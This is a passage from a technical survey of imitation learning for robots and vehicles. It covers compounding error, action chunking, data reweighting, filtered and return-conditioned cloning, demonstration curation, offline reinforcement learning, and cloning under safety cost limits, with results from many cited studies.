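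These habits explain only part of the benefit. Lazzati and colleagues found that chunks also helped on tasks where the current image predicted the actions about equally well. An older observation also helps because it contains less of the student's accumulated error. They proved that, for a class of systems with deterministic, smooth dynamics, the loss of a policy that acts on the current state can grow as 2^H. Acting in chunks of d steps, or with a delay of d steps, reduces the growth to at most order (d + 1)^(H/d). For H = 20 and d = 10, the growth factor falls from about a million to 121. The bound is the same for both methods, so this improvement doesn't require making fewer decisions.

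One proposed explanation for the robomimic results is *implicit ensembling*. An ensemble combines several predictors whose errors partly cancel. A network trained on chunks learns to predict the same action from many earlier observations, and using all of these predictions may bring a similar benefit. Random delays also use these predictions, but without executing any chunk. They performed almost as well as chunks on Tool Hang, and as well or better in three tasks on a real robot arm.

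The evidence that a chunk acts as an ensemble is suggestive but incomplete. On Tool Hang, averaging the predictions from different delays gave 42.2%, worse than a single fixed delay, although averaging is the usual way to combine an ensemble. Combining separately trained policies improved all the results, but it would probably help whether or not a chunk already acts as an ensemble. Delays also did not work as a substitute for chunks when the robot acted 50 to 60 times a second instead of 15 to 20. At the higher rate, a person's consecutive actions are closely linked, and short chunks preserve that link.

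Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested the role of human habits more directly by changing the teacher. Their students predicted 15 actions from the two latest images and carried out between 1 and 15 of them before looking again. With human demonstrations of four simulated tasks, an intermediate number worked best. With a scripted teacher whose action depended only on what the student could see, looking again after every action was best or nearly best. When they added pauses and repeated alignment movements to the script for one task, furniture assembly, carrying out more actions before looking again helped once more.

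Compounding error had a smaller effect in that task. With only 100 demonstrations from the plain script, carrying out four actions at a time worked best. With 200 or more, most of this advantage disappeared. Three rounds of a DAgger-like method, each with 40 corrections, barely changed the best chunk length for policies cloned from the script with pauses. The corrections contained the same pauses, so they could not remove the ambiguity.

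This appears to conflict with the Tool Hang experiment, where the teacher had no human habits and chunks still helped. Zeng and colleagues suggest that 100 trajectories were too few, which agrees with their result at that size. They also suggest that keeping only the successful episodes of a teacher that failed about 30% of the time made its actions depend on the past. This second explanation is doubtful, because a deterministic teacher takes the same action in a given state whether the episode later succeeds or fails. The two experiments are consistent if compounding error matters most when data are scarce and human habits still matter when data are plentiful.

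A longer memory deals with the habits without making the robot carry out many actions before looking again. In the furniture task, students that saw 16 or 20 recent images did best when they carried out only one or two actions at a time. With 1,000 demonstrations from the script with pauses, the best of these students succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best student that saw two images. On a real robot that had to shake a single pill out of a bottle, a student that saw eight images and carried out two actions at a time succeeded 90% of the time. The best result with two images was 75%, with eight actions at a time. Each real-robot figure comes from 20 attempts, so the difference could be due to chance.

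Longer memories need more data, and Lazzati and colleagues report that policies with a full history usually perform poorly on small datasets. For generated data, how much history to use depends on the generator. A solver or trained policy that acts on the current state gives the student no pauses to copy, provided the student sees the same state. A program generates MimicGen's trajectories from human motions, so they can still contain human pauses.

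### Perturbed driving logs

Engineers can also add recoveries after collecting the data, as Pomerleau did with shifted camera images. *ChauffeurNet*, by Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), applied this idea to driving logs after plain cloning of 30 million examples was not enough. The program moved the car sideways and turned it at one point of a recorded drive, then fitted a smooth path through that point and back to the driver's actual route. The student's input was a map of the scene drawn from above, so the program could redraw it from the new position without having to generate a camera image.

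Some of the altered paths left the road or hit another vehicle. Training penalized these events separately, so the student did not simply copy those paths. Training also gave the altered examples less weight than the real ones, to keep the student from learning to drive as if it were always recovering.

This method needs no further driving and no access to the driver, but it derives the corrective action from geometry, so the fitted path may be wrong on ice or at high speed, where the car cannot follow it. The other vehicles also keep to their recorded paths, although real drivers would react to a car that swerved. As with ALVINN, the data cover only the kinds of error the designer thought to add.

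### Reweighting the training states

Sometimes the dataset contains the right states in the wrong proportions. A sensor may record more often in one place than another, or a generator may succeed mostly from easy starts. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, propose DrilDICE, a method that gives more weight to states that may be under-represented and that the student copies badly. It solves

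$$\min_\pi\;\max_{d}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\left[\ell(s,\pi)\right]-\alpha\,D(d\,\Vert\,d_{\mathcal D})$$

d is a possible distribution of states and actions, and d_𝒟 is the distribution in the dataset. The inner maximisation selects the distribution on which the student does worst. The divergence D, with strength α, keeps d close to the data, because an estimate based on a few heavily weighted examples would be unreliable.

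Without another restriction, the method could put too much weight on states that no policy would visit so often. DrilDICE therefore requires the time spent in each state to agree with how often episodes start there or arrive from other states:

$$\sum_a d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{\bar s,\bar a}T(s\mid\bar s,\bar a)\,d(\bar s,\bar a)$$

Here p₀ is the initial distribution, T gives the transition probabilities and γ is the discount factor. In practice, the method estimates the weights from recorded transitions, so each example must include the next state as well as the action.

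Seo and colleagues first tested this on a grid with four rooms. They raised one room's share of the data from 8.9% to 40%, which left fewer examples from the other rooms. The average score in the worst quarter of episodes was 55 out of 100 with plain cloning and 80 with DrilDICE. On three simulated robots with deliberately unbalanced data, DrilDICE had the highest average score of the six methods in 17 of 18 settings. In one of these 17, the Walker2d score rose from 30.4 to 77.6.

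Reweighting can't replace missing examples. In the two-system example, x is zero in every demonstration, so no choice of weights can reveal the right value of k. When most of the HalfCheetah data came from late in the episode, plain cloning scored 2.4 and DrilDICE 5.7. With mostly early steps, they scored 72.7 and 77.1. DrilDICE also assumes that all the recorded actions are correct, and it does not directly show the student how to recover from its own mistakes.

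### Stopping in unfamiliar states

If the data do not determine the right action, a student can stop instead of guessing. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study this option in *Learning When to Stop* for a student that moves to an environment with different dynamics. The student has the teacher's states and actions from the training environment, but only the teacher's states from the new one. For a car, the states from the new environment might come from dashcam videos from another city, which show where good drivers went but not how they steered.

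The method first finds the candidate policies that match every training example. It runs one of them and uses some of the others as *validators*. The student continues as long as all the validators would take the same action and stops at the first disagreement. If a student has only driven on dry roads, its validators might agree on a clear street but choose different actions on snow.

Using every matching candidate as a validator could make the student stop far too often. Goel and colleagues use the teacher's states from the new environment to choose a small set of validators that usually detects a disagreement in time. The number they need depends on how many missed disagreements they tolerate and the confidence they want, but not on episode length or the number of candidates.

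For deterministic policies, the method guarantees that the student rarely stops in the training environment and that, in the new environment, it incurs little more penalty than the teacher up to the point where it stops. With n trajectories from each environment, both bounds shrink roughly in proportion to √(ln|Π|/n), where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. A tight guarantee can require a lot of data. With a million candidates and a million trajectories from each environment, one setting of the method guarantees, with 95% confidence, an extra penalty of at most about 8% of the maximum. The student's actual performance may be much better.

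Continuous actions also cause a problem here, because two candidates that fit the data almost equally well will usually differ by a tiny amount, and a rule that requires exact agreement would stop the student almost at once. A tolerance would let the student continue, but differences within the tolerance could still grow as they do in the two-system example.

The guarantee also covers only the penalties incurred before the student stops. A robot arm can often freeze safely, but a car on a motorway needs a separate controller to bring it to the side of the road, and that controller has to work in the same unfamiliar conditions that made the student stop.

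## How data quality and coverage set the return

The bounds on compounding error limit how far a student's return can fall below its teacher's, but the student can still perform poorly if the teacher does. Cloning treats every action in the data as correct, even though generated data often mix good and bad trajectories, for example when they come from early and late versions of a policy or from a planner that sometimes runs out of time.

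### A perfect clone earns the average

Suppose half of the lane-keeping drives come from a planner whose average return is 90 and half from one that averages 30. A perfect clone of the pooled data averages 60. It takes each action in each state as often as the data do, so it starts with the same mix of actions. This leads to the same mix of states at the second step, then the same mix of actions there, and so on to the end of the episode. For n trajectories with returns G₁ to Gₙ,

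$$J(\pi_{\mathcal D})=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}G_i$$

The equation holds for large n if the returns come from real rollouts, the state includes everything that affects what happens next, and the student's input includes how far the episode has progressed.

A student that does not sample its actions can do better or worse than the average of its training data. If a good teacher slips at random at 10% of steps, a student that takes the most common action in each state leaves out the slips and can outperform the data. When bad actions dominate, the student can do worse. Bedi (2026), in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a bowl and carry it to a plate, using 80 demonstrations. In 64 of them the gripper opened too early and dropped the bowl, so 20% of the demonstrations succeeded. The student succeeded in only 3.3% of attempts.

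### Filtered cloning

One way to improve the data is to clone only the trajectories with the highest returns. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) tested this by cloning the top 10%, 25% or 40% of recorded data, ranked by return. Filtering helped little when all the data came from one mediocre policy. The best filter raised the score from 77.3 to 80.9 on Walker2d and from 63.9 to 65.9 on Hopper, and no filter helped on HalfCheetah. A filter can only choose among behaviours that the data contain. Filtering matters far more when half the data come from an expert, as in Hepburn and Montana's mixed datasets.

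A stricter filter raises the average return of the remaining data but leaves the student less to learn from. Suppose n trajectories have returns that range evenly from 0 to 100, entirely because of differences in skill. If a designer keeps the top share k, the remaining trajectories average 100 − 50k. If the copying error is 500 divided by the number of trajectories kept, the student's return is roughly

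$$J(k)\approx 100-50k-\frac{500}{kn}$$

With 100 trajectories, the student's return is 45 if the designer keeps them all, 68 with the best 32, and 45 with only the best ten. With 10,000 trajectories, keeping about 316, or 3%, is best and gives a return of 97. Larger datasets therefore allow stricter filters. In practice the copying error is unknown, and Chen and colleagues note that the only way to find the best share to keep is to run the resulting policies.

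The kind of trajectory matters as well as the number. Keeping only the drives with the highest returns tends to remove hard starts, as MimicGen's success filter does, even when the planner handled them well. Comparing each drive only with others that had similar starts would reduce this bias.

### Return-conditioned cloning

Another approach keeps every trajectory but labels each action with the total reward that followed it, called the *return-to-go*. The student learns which actions preceded which returns:

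$$\max_\theta\sum_{(s_t,a_t)\in\mathcal D}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,\hat R_t),\qquad \hat R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{H}r_{t'}$$

When the student runs, an operator asks for a high return, such as 90. If the car then earns a reward of 1, the target for the next step falls to 89. Chen and colleagues' Decision Transformer receives recent states, actions and returns-to-go along with the current ones. *RvS* (2021) describes a broader family of such methods, in which the label can also be a goal that the trajectory reached.

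The table gives average scores for the three simulated robots that Hepburn and Montana also used. CQL (conservative Q-learning) is an offline reinforcement learning method that keeps its value estimates low to avoid overestimating actions with little support in the data.

| Source of the recorded data | Plain cloning | Decision Transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mediocre policy | 61.4 | 61.4 | 60.5 |
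| That policy's training history | 22.9 | 62.0 | 40.5 |
| Mediocre and expert policies | 58.7 | 100.8 | 90.7 |

Asking for a high return made no difference when one mediocre policy had produced all the data, but it made a large difference when the data were mixed. The table probably exaggerates this benefit, because Hepburn and Montana's plain clones averaged 34.3 and 77.1 on the two kinds of mixed data.

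Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, compared return conditioning with filtering, which discards the poor trajectories. A return-conditioned student can still learn from those trajectories how to behave in general, but it has to represent poor behaviour as well as good, which may require a larger network.

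Both methods need data that contain whole episodes with high returns. Suppose an episode consists of 20 separate choices, each worth one point if it is right, and the policy that generated the data chose at random. Each right choice appears in half of the trajectories, but only about one trajectory in a million gets all 20 right. The trajectories with at least 14 points, the top 6%, average 14.5, and a student that makes each choice as often as it appears in them also averages 14.5. Taking the most common choice each time would get all 20 right in this example, but not in one where wrong choices are more common in the data. Offline reinforcement learning can estimate the value of each choice separately and combine the right ones.

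Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed the problem with a point moving on a plane, using data from a random walk. In one version, the reward was 1 inside a goal region and −1 in a larger ring around it. Walks that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring, so few if any had a positive return, and the return-conditioned students never learned to achieve a positive return. When the reward rose gradually towards the goal, the same methods worked well.

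### When filtering selects luck

A trajectory can also have a high return because the policy was lucky. Suppose a policy chooses once between a gamble that returns +10 or −10 with equal probability and a safe action that returns 1. The data contain 50 trials of each, and 25 of the gambles won. A clone of all the data gambles half the time, so its average return is 0.5. If a filter keeps only the trajectories that returned 10, every remaining example is a winning gamble. A clone of the filtered data always gambles, so its average return is 0, even though the average return in that data is 10.

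A milder filter that removes only the losses leaves 25 wins and 50 safe choices. The clone then gambles a third of the time and earns an average return of 0.67. In this example, the milder filter raises the return and the strict filter lowers it, and collecting more data changes neither result.

Return conditioning has the same problem. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and Brandfonbrener and colleagues both use Bayes' rule to work out what a perfect return-conditioned student does. If β is the policy that generated the data, the student's policy for a target return R is

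$$\pi_R(a\mid s)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(R\mid s,a)}{P(R\mid s)}$$

For the gamble and a target of 10, this gives 0.5 × 0.5/0.25 = 1, so the student always gambles. Its chance of winning 10 doubles from 25% to 50%, but its average return falls. Selection makes the chosen outcome more likely, but it doesn't always raise the average.

The two do coincide when the return is simply 1 for success and 0 for failure. For a single decision, let p(a) be how often the data take action a, g(a) its chance of success, and ḡ the average success rate in the data. A perfect clone of the successes then succeeds at a rate of

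$$\frac{\sum_a p(a)\,g(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)\,g(a)}=\bar g+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\bar g}$$

This is never below ḡ, but it can be far below the best possible rate. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, a good action is rare in the data but almost always succeeds, and a bad action is common but almost always fails. Suppose the good action makes up 1% of the data and succeeds 99% of the time, while the bad action makes up the other 99% and succeeds 1% of the time. Each then accounts for half of the successes, so a clone of the successes picks each action half the time and succeeds 50% of the time. The success rate in the data is only 2%, but always taking the good action would give 99%.

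*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) tested return conditioning on three tasks that involve chance, each with a best possible average score of 1. In the first, a safe action always scores 1, and one of the alternatives is a gamble that also scores 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A student with a target of 1 therefore gambles in a third of cases and averages −0.17. In the experiments, return-conditioned students scored at most −0.02 on this task, 0.80 at Connect Four against a partly random opponent, and 0.57 in the puzzle game 2048.

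Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, scored 1.00, 0.99 and 0.81. It groups trajectories so that knowing a trajectory's group does not help predict how the environment will respond. It then labels each trajectory with its group's average return. In the first gambling example, wins and losses would share a group with an average of 0, and the safe choices would form a group with an average of 1. Asking for a return of 1 would then select the safe action.

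Even rare luck can mislead a return-conditioned student. Let ε be the largest probability that a step turns out differently from usual, and α the probability of the target return in the data. If the target falls by each reward received, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that the student's average return falls short of the target by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

If nothing is random after the start and the data include the best achievable return, a perfectly cloned policy conditioned on that return is optimal. But suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.99, and another gives 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 always takes the second action and averages 0.01.

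Paster and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks hide this problem because they are nearly deterministic. When a simulator generates the data, engineers can repeat each action or policy from the same state with different random events and filter on the average return. This may take many repeats. For the ±10 gamble, it takes about 1,000 trials to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.3. Filtering on cost can also select lucky trajectories, such as a dangerous drive that happened to end well.

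### Scoring demonstrations without using their returns

Some datasets record no returns, or contain only successes, so engineers need another way to rank the trajectories. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, propose a score called DemInf. It estimates how much each demonstration adds to the mutual information between states S and actions A:

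$$I(S;A)=\mathcal H(A)-\mathcal H(A\mid S)$$

Here 𝓗 is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The second term favours demonstrations whose actions are easy to predict from the state, because a student can copy these more accurately. Without the first term, a robot that always did the same thing would score best. DemInf compresses states and actions into a few numbers each, estimates the information from the distances between neighbouring examples, and averages the result over each demonstration. Scoring single steps would be risky, because the moment a gripper closes is hard to predict but essential to the task.

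On the robomimic task Can, which has 300 human demonstrations of mixed quality, filtering with DemInf improved the success rate by more than 10% over training on all the data. In a test where a real robot had to put a pen in a cup, half of the 60 demonstrations were deliberately poor. A student trained on DemInf's best 30 did much better than one trained on a random 30, but slightly worse than one trained on all 60. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the network needed more data to learn to interpret the images in this harder task, even if the actions were poor. DemInf can also favour demonstrations with long pauses, since doing nothing is very predictable.

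Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate how each demonstration affects the student's return. They first train a student on all the data and run it, scoring each rollout τ as R(τ) = 1 for success or −1 for failure. For a demonstration ξ, they then calculate

$$\Psi(\xi)=\mathbb E_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

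ψ estimates how the log-probability of the student's action a′ would change if training gave slightly more weight to the demonstrated pair (s, a). A demonstration scores well if it encourages the actions in successful rollouts and badly if it encourages those in failures. The method needs no retraining to estimate these effects, and 25 to 100 rollouts were usually enough to rank the demonstrations.

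In one test, a real robot had to move a recycling bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and one third picked it up. Agia and colleagues then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked, and the student failed every time. When trained on demonstrations curated with CUPID, it succeeded in 84–88% of attempts. Curating with DemInf did not help, because the pick-up motions were more varied and looked like poor demonstrations. CUPID had an advantage in this comparison because it could use rollouts with the altered bin, while DemInf had only the original data.

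In another test, the demonstrations often paired a white background with pulling a book out horizontally, and the student pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top. CUPID removed many of these demonstrations and raised the success rate from 44% to 84%.

The demonstrations that people rated highest did not always produce the best students. CUPID often selected lower-rated demonstrations than DemInf, but its students matched or outperformed DemInf's on the robomimic tasks. The simple task Lift needed only about 15% of the data, while removing almost any demonstration hurt performance on Square. Hejna and colleagues did improve a student on Square by filtering, but they used a simpler network. Agia and colleagues used a diffusion policy, which can represent several ways of doing a task and may therefore suffer less from mixed data.

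*Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) scores training data against a small set of good demonstrations instead of using the student's returns. The method calculates the direction in which each training pair would push the network's parameters, and compares it with the direction for every pair in the demonstrations. A training pair's score is its highest similarity to any demonstration pair, and a trajectory's score is the average over its pairs.

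A selection method with ten successes as its reference set was tested on 200 simulated attempts to put a can in a bin, half of them failures. A student trained on the 100 attempts it selected succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best competing selection method. With 100 real attempts to grasp a banana, 40 of them failures, the figures were 86.7% and 56.7%. In both tests, the number of trajectories kept equalled the true number of successes, which engineers may not know. A simulator could also have identified the failures directly.

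Another test had 80 demonstrations with four other objects and no deliberate failures, so a success check would not have helped. The method selected the half most relevant to picking up a banana, and the resulting student succeeded 93.3% of the time. Selecting single steps instead of whole trajectories gave worse results in the grasping task because it kept too many moments of grasping and too few of reaching.

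### Finding defects is not the same as improving the policy

Bedi's bowl experiment used each of seven scores to select 60 of the 80 demonstrations for training, then compared how well the scores identified defective demonstrations and how well the resulting students performed. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random clean demonstration above a random defective one, so chance is 0.5. The last column gives the mean and standard deviation over three training runs, with 30 attempts each.

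| Score used to select demonstrations | AUROC | Student's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness and gripper timing combined | 0.761 | 91.1% ± 1.6 |
| Similarity to the average clean trajectory | 0.638 | 90.0% ± 0.0 |
| Low variation in actions | 0.280 | 77.8% ± 12.6 |
| Smoothness | 0.447 | 63.3% ± 30.7 |
| Distance to nearest clean demonstrations | 0.712 | 58.9% ± 41.7 |
| Gripper timing | 0.804 | 13.3% ± 16.6 |
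| Isolation forest (an outlier detector) | 0.440 | 3.3% ± 0.0 |

The best detector of defective demonstrations, gripper timing, produced a student that succeeded only 13.3% of the time. A weaker detector (AUROC 0.638) produced a student with a 90.0% success rate, close to the 93.3% Bedi obtained by training on the 16 clean demonstrations alone. Bedi's explanation is that gripper timing favoured defective demonstrations in which the gripper opened relatively late, and removed some clean ones.

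The selection rule makes these results hard to interpret. Only 16 of the 80 demonstrations were clean, so at least 44 of the 60 kept were defective, whichever score was used. Even a perfect detector would only have reduced the defective share from 80% to 73%. The experiment therefore mostly tested which 20 demonstrations to remove. Since students trained on mostly defective data succeeded either 90% or 3% of the time, small changes in the data may have determined whether the network held the bowl or dropped it. The experiment also covered only one task and one type of defect, and computing the score that led to 90.0% requires a set of clean demonstrations for comparison.

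Episode length can make a detector look much better than it is. Defective episodes ran for 500 steps, while successful ones ended after about 325. Before Bedi cut all episodes to 324 steps, several scores, including path length, had an AUROC of 1.0. After the cut, the AUROC for path length fell to 0.5.

### When more data does not help

Adding trajectories reduces copying error only if they contain something the student still needs and can learn. MimicGen's gains, for instance, had mostly levelled off after 1,000 demonstrations. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) tested a much wider range with a robot version of the tabletop game Klask, in which two players move magnetic pegs to knock a ball into each other's goal.

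Sohm and colleagues had a policy trained by reinforcement learning play against itself in simulation, then trained student policies to clone this teacher from 80,000, 250,000, 1 million and 5 million recorded time steps, with five training runs at each size. On held-out data, the students predicted 44%, 57%, 62% and 67% of the variation in the teacher's actions as the dataset grew, but their game results stayed about 0.015 goals per episode below the teacher's at every size. On the real robot, the student trained on the most data made contact with the ball 31% less often than the teacher and often took longer to reach it again after losing it.

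Sohm and colleagues attribute the plateau to distribution shift, which is plausible because all the data came from the teacher's own games. But the student network, with two layers of 64 units, may have been too small to represent the teacher. Even with 5 million steps, it failed to predict a third of the variation, and they did not repeat the test with a larger network.

The score is also imprecise, because policies in this study averaged about one goal per ten episodes. If each training run's policy played 1,000 episodes, as in the study's other tests, chance would give its goal difference a standard error of about 0.014, almost as large as the gap to the teacher. The test could therefore have missed a modest improvement.

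### When offline reinforcement learning does better

Offline reinforcement learning can use rewards to distinguish good actions from bad ones within a trajectory. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared the two approaches for tasks where an episode earns at most 1. Let N be the number of recorded steps, |S| the number of states and H the effective horizon. C* measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the best policy uses a pair and how often the pair appears in the data. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the upper bounds on lost return are

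$$\text{cloning: }\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{|S|H}{N},\qquad \text{offline RL: }\sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}}+\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}$$

If the data come from the best policy, C* is 1 and no method can improve on cloning's worst case. If the data are worse, C* exceeds 1 and the first term for cloning does not shrink as N grows. Both terms for offline reinforcement learning do shrink, provided the data include everything the best policy does.

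Kumar and colleagues identify three situations that favour offline reinforcement learning:

- The data are noisy but include the states and actions that a good policy needs.
- Only a few states are critical. A robot crossing a room can take many paths but has to aim carefully at a narrow doorway. Rewards reveal which deviations are harmless, while cloning tries to copy every movement.
- The student starts from different states than the teacher did.

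Experiments on the first situation used scripted robot-arm tasks. The noisy data included failed attempts, and every dataset for a task was the same size.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Untuned CQL, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-place-open-grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |
| Close-open-grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Open-grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |

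Most of the improvement came from the noisy data, which show what happens after a mistake. Cloning can also benefit from noise, as Zhang and colleagues found, but only if the dataset records the teacher's intended action instead of the noisy one. Offline reinforcement learning can use the noisy actions because the rewards show which ones worked. The table has no result for cloning only the successful noisy trajectories, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit a simple filter would have captured.

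Without tuning, CQL was often no better than cloning, even on expert data. Kumar and colleagues tuned CQL using only the recorded data, but cloning still did better on human demonstrations of opening a door with a robot hand, at 86.3% against 79.1%.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues' later comparison helps explain these mixed results. Offline reinforcement learning did best in mazes, where the recorded trajectories wandered and the policy had to combine parts of different ones. On a pen-turning task, the Decision Transformer did best with only 25 human demonstrations, but offline reinforcement learning caught up with 5,000 expert trajectories. Offline reinforcement learning trains its value estimates partly on its own earlier estimates, so errors can feed back into training where the data are sparse. Cloning avoids this problem because its targets are fixed.

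Kumar and colleagues also argue that the advantage of offline reinforcement learning grows with the horizon, but they hold the number of recorded steps fixed, so longer episodes mean fewer demonstrations. Foster and colleagues hold the number of demonstrations fixed, and their bound shows that cloning's loss need not grow with the horizon.

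## How far a safety constraint passes from the data to the policy

Write R(τ) for the return of a trajectory τ, C(τ) for its cost and κ for the limit that a designer sets on the cost. The constrained problem is then

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[R(\tau)\right]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[C(\tau)\right]\le\kappa$$

Both averages are over the policy's own rollouts. Plain cloning does not use those rollouts, so a designer can apply the limit only to the recorded trajectories, by leaving out the ones that break it.

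### How much margin the data need

Suppose the constraint limits average cost to 10 per episode, and that 80% of the recorded trajectories have a cost of 5 and 20% have a cost of 30. A perfect clone has the same average cost as its data, 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10, so it just meets the constraint, even though one episode in five has a cost of three times the limit. Any copying error that raises the average cost breaks the constraint.

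Cloning only the trajectories that cost 5 gives the student some margin. Suppose an episode costs 100 if the student drifts off course, and that this happens in a share p of episodes. The student then meets the limit if

$$5(1-p)+100p\le 10,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\le\frac{5}{95}\approx 5.3\%$$

Over 100 steps, this allows a probability of drifting off course of only about 0.05% per step.

A stricter filter widens the margin, but only up to a point. If the student drifts in 8% of episodes, the data's average cost must be about 2.2 or less to keep the student within the limit. If it drifts in more than 10%, it would exceed the limit even if the data had no cost. A stricter filter can also make drifting more common by removing recoveries from the data.

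Copying errors often affect cost much more than return. If the student drifts in 10% of episodes, earning nothing and incurring a cost of 100 in each, its return falls by 10% but its average cost rises from 5 to 14.5. By Foster and colleagues' argument, if the student disagrees with a deterministic teacher at least once in a share ρ of episodes, its average cost exceeds the teacher's by at most ρ times the highest possible cost of an episode. If each of 1,000 steps can add one unit of cost, a margin of 5 between the teacher's average cost and the limit is certain to be enough only if ρ is at most 0.5%.

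### Cloning only the safe trajectories

In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of filter on DSRL, their collection of datasets for 38 simulated tasks. The 21 tasks in the SafetyGymnasium simulator include reaching a goal without touching hazards and running fast without breaking a speed limit. The eight in BulletSafetyGym have robots run or circle within boundaries. The nine in MetaDrive involve driving on easy, medium or hard roads in sparse, medium or dense traffic.

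To generate the data, Liu and colleagues trained policies with several reinforcement-learning algorithms that penalise or restrict cost, and gradually raised or lowered the cost limit during training. They merged the recorded trajectories and thinned out those with nearly the same return and cost, which left more than 75,000. The dataset covers a wide range of behaviour, but its proportion of unsafe trajectories depends partly on the thinning and does not match what any single policy would produce.

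Returns are scaled so that 0 is the lowest recorded for each task and 1 is the highest. Costs are divided by the limit, so a relative cost above 1 breaks the constraint. On 15 representative SafetyGymnasium tasks, a policy cloned from all the data had an average return of 0.34 and a relative cost of 2.30. A policy cloned from only the trajectories within the limit had a return of 0.27 and a relative cost of 0.60. Filtering the data therefore cut the cost by about three quarters and the return by about a fifth.

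Each of these scores is an average over three cost limits, which were 20, 40 and 80 in SafetyGymnasium. A policy with a cost of 30 under every limit would exceed the strictest one and still score 0.88.

Averages over tasks also hide failures. The clone of safe data exceeded the limit on seven of the 38 tasks in Liu and colleagues' full results, although they write that it stayed within the limit on every task. The clone of all the data exceeded it on 31.

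The most striking failure was on MetaDrive's hard roads with sparse traffic, where the clone of safe data had a relative cost of 3.25, compared with 1.80 for the clone of all the data. It also earned less than half the other clone's return. On hard roads with medium and dense traffic, its relative cost was only 0.40 and 0.22, respectively. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. The filter may have removed examples that the clone needed to stay on the road, but they published no test of this.

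A longer horizon may explain another group of failures. In the Circle tasks, a robot earns reward for moving around a circle but incurs a cost when it leaves a safe zone. With a car as the robot, the policy cloned from safe data had a relative cost of 0.84 in BulletSafetyGym, but 1.38 and 3.38 on the two versions in SafetyGymnasium. Liu and colleagues point out that the task definitions are almost identical, but SafetyGymnasium has longer episodes made up of shorter steps. The higher costs are consistent with compounding error, although the two simulators also use different physics engines and cost limits.

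A policy cloned from safe data can still take unsafe actions. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) notes that maximising the likelihood of safe examples can still leave some probability of reaching states outside those examples. The method therefore uses the clone only to restrict a policy it trains later.

Researchers still use these clones as baselines, but often under different conditions. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter limits of 10 in SafetyGymnasium and 5 in the other two simulators. Its clone of all the data had relative costs of 7.67 in SafetyGymnasium, 10.58 in BulletSafetyGym and 3.21 in MetaDrive. These figures are not comparable with the 2023 averages, and the study did not include a clone of safe data. Its proposed method, FOCAL, uses learned estimates of reward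 and danger and met the limit on all 26 tasks tested.

*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) includes both clones in its comparison on 15 DSRL tasks. Its own method selects safe data with statistical guarantees that hold for any data distribution. A guarantee about the selected trajectories is useful, but a policy that copies them imperfectly still needs a safety margin.

### Asking for a low cost

Filtering fixes the limit before training and discards unsafe trajectories entirely. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) proposed a policy that can use all the data and adapt to a new limit without retraining. Their Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) extends return conditioning by labelling each step with the cost that followed it (the *cost-to-go*) as well as the return-to-go. When the policy runs, an operator sets a target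 return and a target cost, such as 80 and 10, and the program updates both after each step.

The return and cost targets can conflict. Suppose the best recorded trajectory with a cost of at most 10 has a return of 60 and a cost of 8. A student given a return target of 80 might exceed the cost limit to reach it. Liu and colleagues therefore added relabelled examples to the data. In this case, they would add 20 to all the trajectory's return labels and 2 to all its cost labels. The student then learns to follow the best safe behaviour in the data when it can't reach the return target within the cost limit. The researchers also had the policy sample its actions from a normal distribution, with a training bonus for keeping them varied.

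The table shows average results on five BulletSafetyGym tasks with a limit of 10. Here returns run from 0 to 100.

| Policy | Return | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of safe trajectories | 71.0 | 0.39 |
| Decision Transformer with a cost label | 86.4 | 4.42 |
| CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 |
| CDT without relabelled examples | 85.0 | 1.54 |
| CDT with a deterministic policy | 86.0 | 4.55 |

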